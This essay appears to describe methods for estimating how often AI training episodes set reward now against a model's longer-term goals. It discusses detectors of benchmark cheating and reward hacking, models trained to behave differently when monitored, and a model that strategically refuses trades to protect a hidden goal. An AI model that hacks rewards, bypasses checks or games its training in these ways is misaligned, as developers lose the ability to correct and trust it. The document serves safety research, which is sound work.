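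*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the model could find them. Five reviewers graded 770 transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the model passes), and the team graded another 742 while able to see the output of automatic scanners. Graders often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and they discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Labellers would probably disagree more about conflicts between reward now and outcomes later, because identifying one requires judging what would have happened if the model had acted differently.

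A random sample would consist mostly of the most common kind of episode. Labeling a set number of each kind and weighting the results by each kind's share of all episodes is more efficient. If 90% of episodes come from training with a conflict rate of zero and 10% from training with a rate of 2%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%.

The weights should reflect each kind's share of the updates. Suppose the 10% are agentic attempts, each ten times as long as the others, so that they contain 53% of the tokens. If the algorithm gives every token equal weight, the weighted rate is 1.05%, about five times the rate when every attempt counts equally. Groups in which all attempts earn the same reward should get no weight.

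### What a sample without conflicts can rule out

If labellers find no conflicts in *n* independent episodes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, a bound known as the rule of three. It has 95% confidence because, at a true rate of 3/*n*, a sample of *n* episodes would contain no conflicts only about 5% of the time. If labellers find none in 3,000 episodes, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would be 10,000 conflicts in a training run of ten million episodes.

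Finding no conflicts in a sample of 3,000 might still be useful, even though it couldn't rule them out. By the earlier formula, conflicts this rare would take thousands of updates to remove a goal, so the result could show that they put little direct pressure on it.

If labellers miss some conflicts, the sample must be larger. The bound becomes 3/(*n* × sensitivity), where sensitivity is the share of real conflicts they recognize. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 transcripts with a perfect grader and 119 with one that misses half the cases.

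The rule also applies only if the episodes are independent, and attempts at the same task are not. With sixteen attempts per task, 3,000 attempts cover only about 188 tasks. If the task determines whether there is a conflict, the sample rules out only rates above 1.6%. Labellers should therefore take one attempt from each of 3,000 tasks.

Labelling 3,000 tasks at twenty minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Long agentic tasks could take much longer. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, far more than anyone can read.

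The method's main weakness is that it can miss opportunities that a model ignores. Mohl and colleagues altered some tasks so that the solution was available to the model. Models often did the work honestly anyway, sometimes failing, and the transcripts rarely made clear that the solution had been available. A labeller who reads only transcripts would miss many chances to trade reward for a later outcome, so labellers also need access to the environment.

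### Using a language model as the labeller

A language model can read many more episodes than people can. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software tasks, used a language model to give each of the 1,300 attempts at its 20 tasks a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant that the agent had taken a first step towards cheating, such as reading a solution file, and a score of 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work deliberately bypassed the checks. A similar scale could distinguish a model that considers giving up reward from one that gives it up.

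Developers could reduce how much a language model has to read by filtering first. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing long agent runs that separates scans that need no model calls from scans that a language model has to judge. To find conflicts between reward now and outcomes later, a scan without model calls could pick out attempts in which the agent left notes or sent messages, and a language model could then read only those. But this would miss attempts in which the agent could have left a note and didn't.

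A language model's errors matter a great deal when conflicts are rare. Specificity is the share of conflict-free episodes that the labeller correctly leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that comes from research on medical screening:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

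If the model flags 2% of episodes and its sensitivity is 80%, the estimate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated conflict rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.50% |
| 99.5% | 1.89% |
| 99% | 1.27% |
| 98% | 0 |

At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its classifier had a specificity of 96.8%, so the paper sets its estimate to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs. The specificity figure is based on 94 human-labelled pairs, of which the classifier got three wrong. This sample would be too small to measure a conflict rate of 0.1%.

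Larger samples narrow the confidence interval slowly. If specificity is 99% and is measured on 1,000 conflict-free episodes, the 95% confidence interval around the 1.27% estimate runs from about 0.5% to 2%. Narrowing it to 0.1 percentage points on either side would take about 60,000 conflict-free episodes. People could get the same precision without the language model by labelling about 48,000 episodes themselves.

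Having people check every flag takes far less work. Suppose the model flags 2,000 of 100,000 episodes and people confirm 1,013 of them. Dividing 1,013 by the 80% sensitivity gives about 1,266 episodes, which is again a rate of 1.27%. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, and chance contributes an error of only about 0.08 percentage points.

The estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because it requires finding the conflicts that the model missed. In this example, only about one in 390 unflagged episodes contains a conflict. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws, enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within about 8.5 points. To find more flaws, they reviewed similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weighted the results to correct for this. If they had checked 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts, each would have counted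 as 20. Even so, they had trouble finding 100 flaws.

Their scanners made many errors:

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the model | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

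If 1% of transcripts contained a flaw, only 2–8% of these scanners' flags would be correct. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize the scanners, so better ones are probably possible.

Detectors of reward hacking do better, at least on short transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly small, cheap models on about 5,000 responses. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses. If one episode in a thousand contained a conflict, at least 95% of the flags from a detector with that false-alarm rate would be wrong. The four strongest models with full results were also 11–16 percentage points less accurate on transcripts in which an agent used tools over many turns. *RH-Detect* left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, but Xiaomi's average training attempt is more than three times that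 length. Conflicts that the model did not exploit may be even harder to detect.

A labeller's error rates can also differ between kinds of training. Suppose developers measure a specificity of 99% on maths and use it to correct the results for agentic tasks, where the true figure is 97%. If the agentic tasks contain no conflicts at all, the corrected rate will be 2.5%. Lee and colleagues show that their correction carries over to new data if the labeller's errors depend only on the true answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly. For one judge grading biology answers, the denominator of the correction, which would be 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could reverse which one appeared better. Developers would therefore need a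 separate set of human labels for each kind of training, and perhaps for each new version of the model.

When a detector flags nothing, that is also weak evidence that conflicts are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge for commercial agents. The judge caught only about a fifth of known types of defect and flagged nothing in one dataset. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, but the rule of three gives an upper limit if the detector's sensitivity is known. If a detector catches one conflict in five, zero flags in 3,000 independent episodes are consistent with a true rate of up to 0.5%.

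### Comparing matched models

Researchers can also look for conflicts without recognizing them in a transcript. They would give one of two copies of a model a beyond-episode goal, run both copies on the same tasks and compare their rewards. If the altered copy consistently earns less on a task, its goal probably conflicts with reward there. The average difference across the whole mix of tasks estimates *pD* + *c*, which sets the pressure in the earlier formula, so this method measures how much reward the goal loses as well as how often it conflicts with reward.

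No one has published such a comparison across a realistic training mix, but researchers have built suitable models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how to instill a goal in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers put the model in a workspace where a user, a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it to serve one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did, had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained it on the rewritten attempts. A researcher could use the same steps to train a model to please next year's maintainers.

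The other copy needs training that is as similar as possible, or the comparison will also measure side effects of the training. For example, *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which studies models that behave differently when monitored, uses a control model with some of the same training in tool use, because a model without that training struggled to format its tool calls. A difference in reward caused by bad formatting would not be evidence about the goal.

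The overall comparison requires many more attempts when conflicts are rare. Suppose both models pass about half of their tasks and each conflict lowers reward by half a point. If the altered model acts on a conflict in 5% of episodes, each model needs about 6,300 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it does so in 0.1% of episodes, each model needs about 16 million attempts, more than 600 of Xiaomi's updates contain.

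Comparing the two models task by task takes much less computation. About sixteen attempts per task by each model can reveal a conflict that lowers the score by half a point. For 10,000 tasks, that is 320,000 attempts. If ten of the tasks contain such a conflict, about 250 others will appear to contain one by chance, so researchers would have to rerun all the tasks flagged. The effort penalty would be harder to find this way, because it should appear as a tiny difference on nearly every task instead of a large difference on a few.

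This method covers only goals that someone thought to instil. An instilled goal may also be cruder than one that develops in training, and the altered model would then act on it too often. If the altered model learns to hold back strategically, the two copies will earn about the same reward even where conflicts are common.

### Tracing the effects of training

Influence tracing estimates what training did to a tendency, whatever the reason. Researchers begin with a test of the tendency, such as how likely a model is to plant the coin tree. They calculate which small change to the weights would increase that likelihood fastest, then compare it with the change that came from a training episode. To a first approximation,

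influence = learning rate × (gradient from the episode · gradient of the test)

The dot product is positive if the episode pushed the weights in a direction that makes planting the tree more likely, and negative if it made planting less likely. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) adapts this calculation to measure how individual prompts affect performance in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To make the calculation manageable, the paper treats a full pass through the training data as one large step and ignores changes to the weights during that pass. Using the calculation to trace a long-range tendency is only a proposal so far. Calculating a gradient for every episode would also repeat much of the computation done in training.

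*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a simpler way to account for an entire update. It shows that the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between how strongly a response shows the trait and the proportional change in that response's probability. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for a trait whose scoring doesn't change. Suppose half of all responses give up reward for a later outcome. If an update makes each of those 1% less likely and every other response 1% more likely, the covariance is −0.005, and the share that give up reward falls from 50% to 49.5%.

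Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, no better than guessing among the four options, showed almost no such tendency. The covariance estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change.

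The experiment is a good template for studying conflicts because it varies how often training rewards a habit and then measures how the habit changes. But the equation only accounts for changes that have already happened, and it can't separate the effect of conflicts from the effect of anything else correlated with the trait. If responses that mention the distant future also tend to be long, a length penalty will make them rarer even if no task offered a choice between reward now and a later outcome. Influence tracing has the same limitation. Both methods can show whether training is pushing against a long-range tendency, but not how often conflicts occur.

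Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, sometimes adding a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it went to.

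Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them. Training on one object also raises the value of similar objects. In the simplest version, where every feature is equally noticeable and the agent starts with no preferences, training on a red cross gives a red ring half the cross's value, because they share one of their two features. The full method also learns which features matter more to the agents, and shape generally mattered more than colour. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

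Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued the new object's other feature less than they would have otherwise. By analogy, if a model already wants coins at any time, later training that rewards coins within ten minutes might teach it little about the time limit. This is speculation, because agents in the mazes never had to choose between reward now and reward later.

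Researchers could study conflicts between reward now and outcomes later by adding such choices to the mazes, along with a number for how much the agent values later outcomes. The method works on whole stages of training, so it might show that a coding stage weakened a long-range preference but not which episodes were responsible. Brown and Young used small agents with a single design and trained each once. Nobody has shown that ten numbers, or even a thousand, could describe a language model's goals in this way.

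### Planting conflicts

Developers can create conflicts between reward now and outcomes later instead of searching for them. Carlsmith proposes this for a model that may have learned to want gold coins over all time. The developer offers the model fewer coins in the current episode in return for more coins later, and trains it against that choice if it accepts. Pursuing the long-term goal then no longer coincides with earning reward.

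Researchers could also use planted conflicts to test whether the frequency of conflicts matters. They could train several copies of a model with planted conflicts in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of episodes, then test each copy on tasks very different from the planted ones. The results would show whether a few conflicts change a model's behaviour everywhere or only in similar tasks, which the earlier formula does not settle. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

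Developers could also use planted cases to measure a labeller's sensitivity, though the result might overstate it. When Mohl and colleagues told models to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners almost always detected it, but the researchers considered these cases much less realistic. They excluded all artificial flaws when measuring the final scanners' accuracy.

When a model refuses the later coins in a planted conflict, it is hard to tell why. It might take the coins now because it only wants coins in this episode, because it doesn't believe the later coins exist, or because it wants to collect coins over all time and is strategically passing up the later ones to protect that goal. Its action and reward would be the same in all three cases.

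Suppose, for illustration, that a model is as likely to have the long-range goal as not, and that it would accept the trade 90% of the time if it has the goal and 1% of the time if it doesn't. A refusal then lowers the chance that the model has the goal from 50% to 9%. But if a model with the goal understands its training and refuses 95% of the time, a refusal lowers the chance only to 49%.

Carlsmith therefore sees more promise in planting conflicts before a model understands its situation. For language models, that period may be over before reinforcement learning begins, because their pretraining text includes descriptions of how developers train AI. Testing earlier checkpoints or telling the model that no update will follow could help, but a model that suspects a trap might not believe what it is told. If a model did accept such a trade, that would still be informative.

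Training against planted trades also makes them less useful as a test, since the model may learn only to refuse that kind of offer. A developer who wants to keep measuring should leave some kinds of trade out of training.

### What outsiders can use

Much of this work is possible with public data and open models, but a measurement of a leading model's training requires the developer's cooperation.

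| Method | What outsiders can do | What requires the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling episodes | Label public preference data and attempts in open environments | Sample the attempts that actually trained the model |
| Comparing matched models | Instil goals in open models and compare them on open tasks | Run the comparison on the full, private task mix |
| Tracing influence | Train small models and save every version | Use the gradients and successive versions of a leading model |
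| Planting conflicts | Vary the frequency in small training runs | Add conflicts to the training of a leading model |

Public transcripts are useful for developing and testing labellers. Mohl and colleagues have released their scanners and transcripts from eleven agentic tests, and Quan and colleagues combined eleven public datasets into a collection of 92,761 entries. But these entries aren't a random sample of anyone's training data. Quan and colleagues tried to include similar numbers of hacks and clean responses, so the share of hacks in their collection doesn't show how common hacking is.

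The environments and data that NVIDIA released with its model, and fully open models such as Olmo 3, are better places to start a count. An outsider could label a few thousand of their tasks and publish the codebook. For a closed model, the developer could label its own tasks with the same codebook and publish the rates without releasing any transcripts. It would also have to publish each kind of training's share of the updates, because the rates for individual environments can't be combined into an overall rate without those shares.
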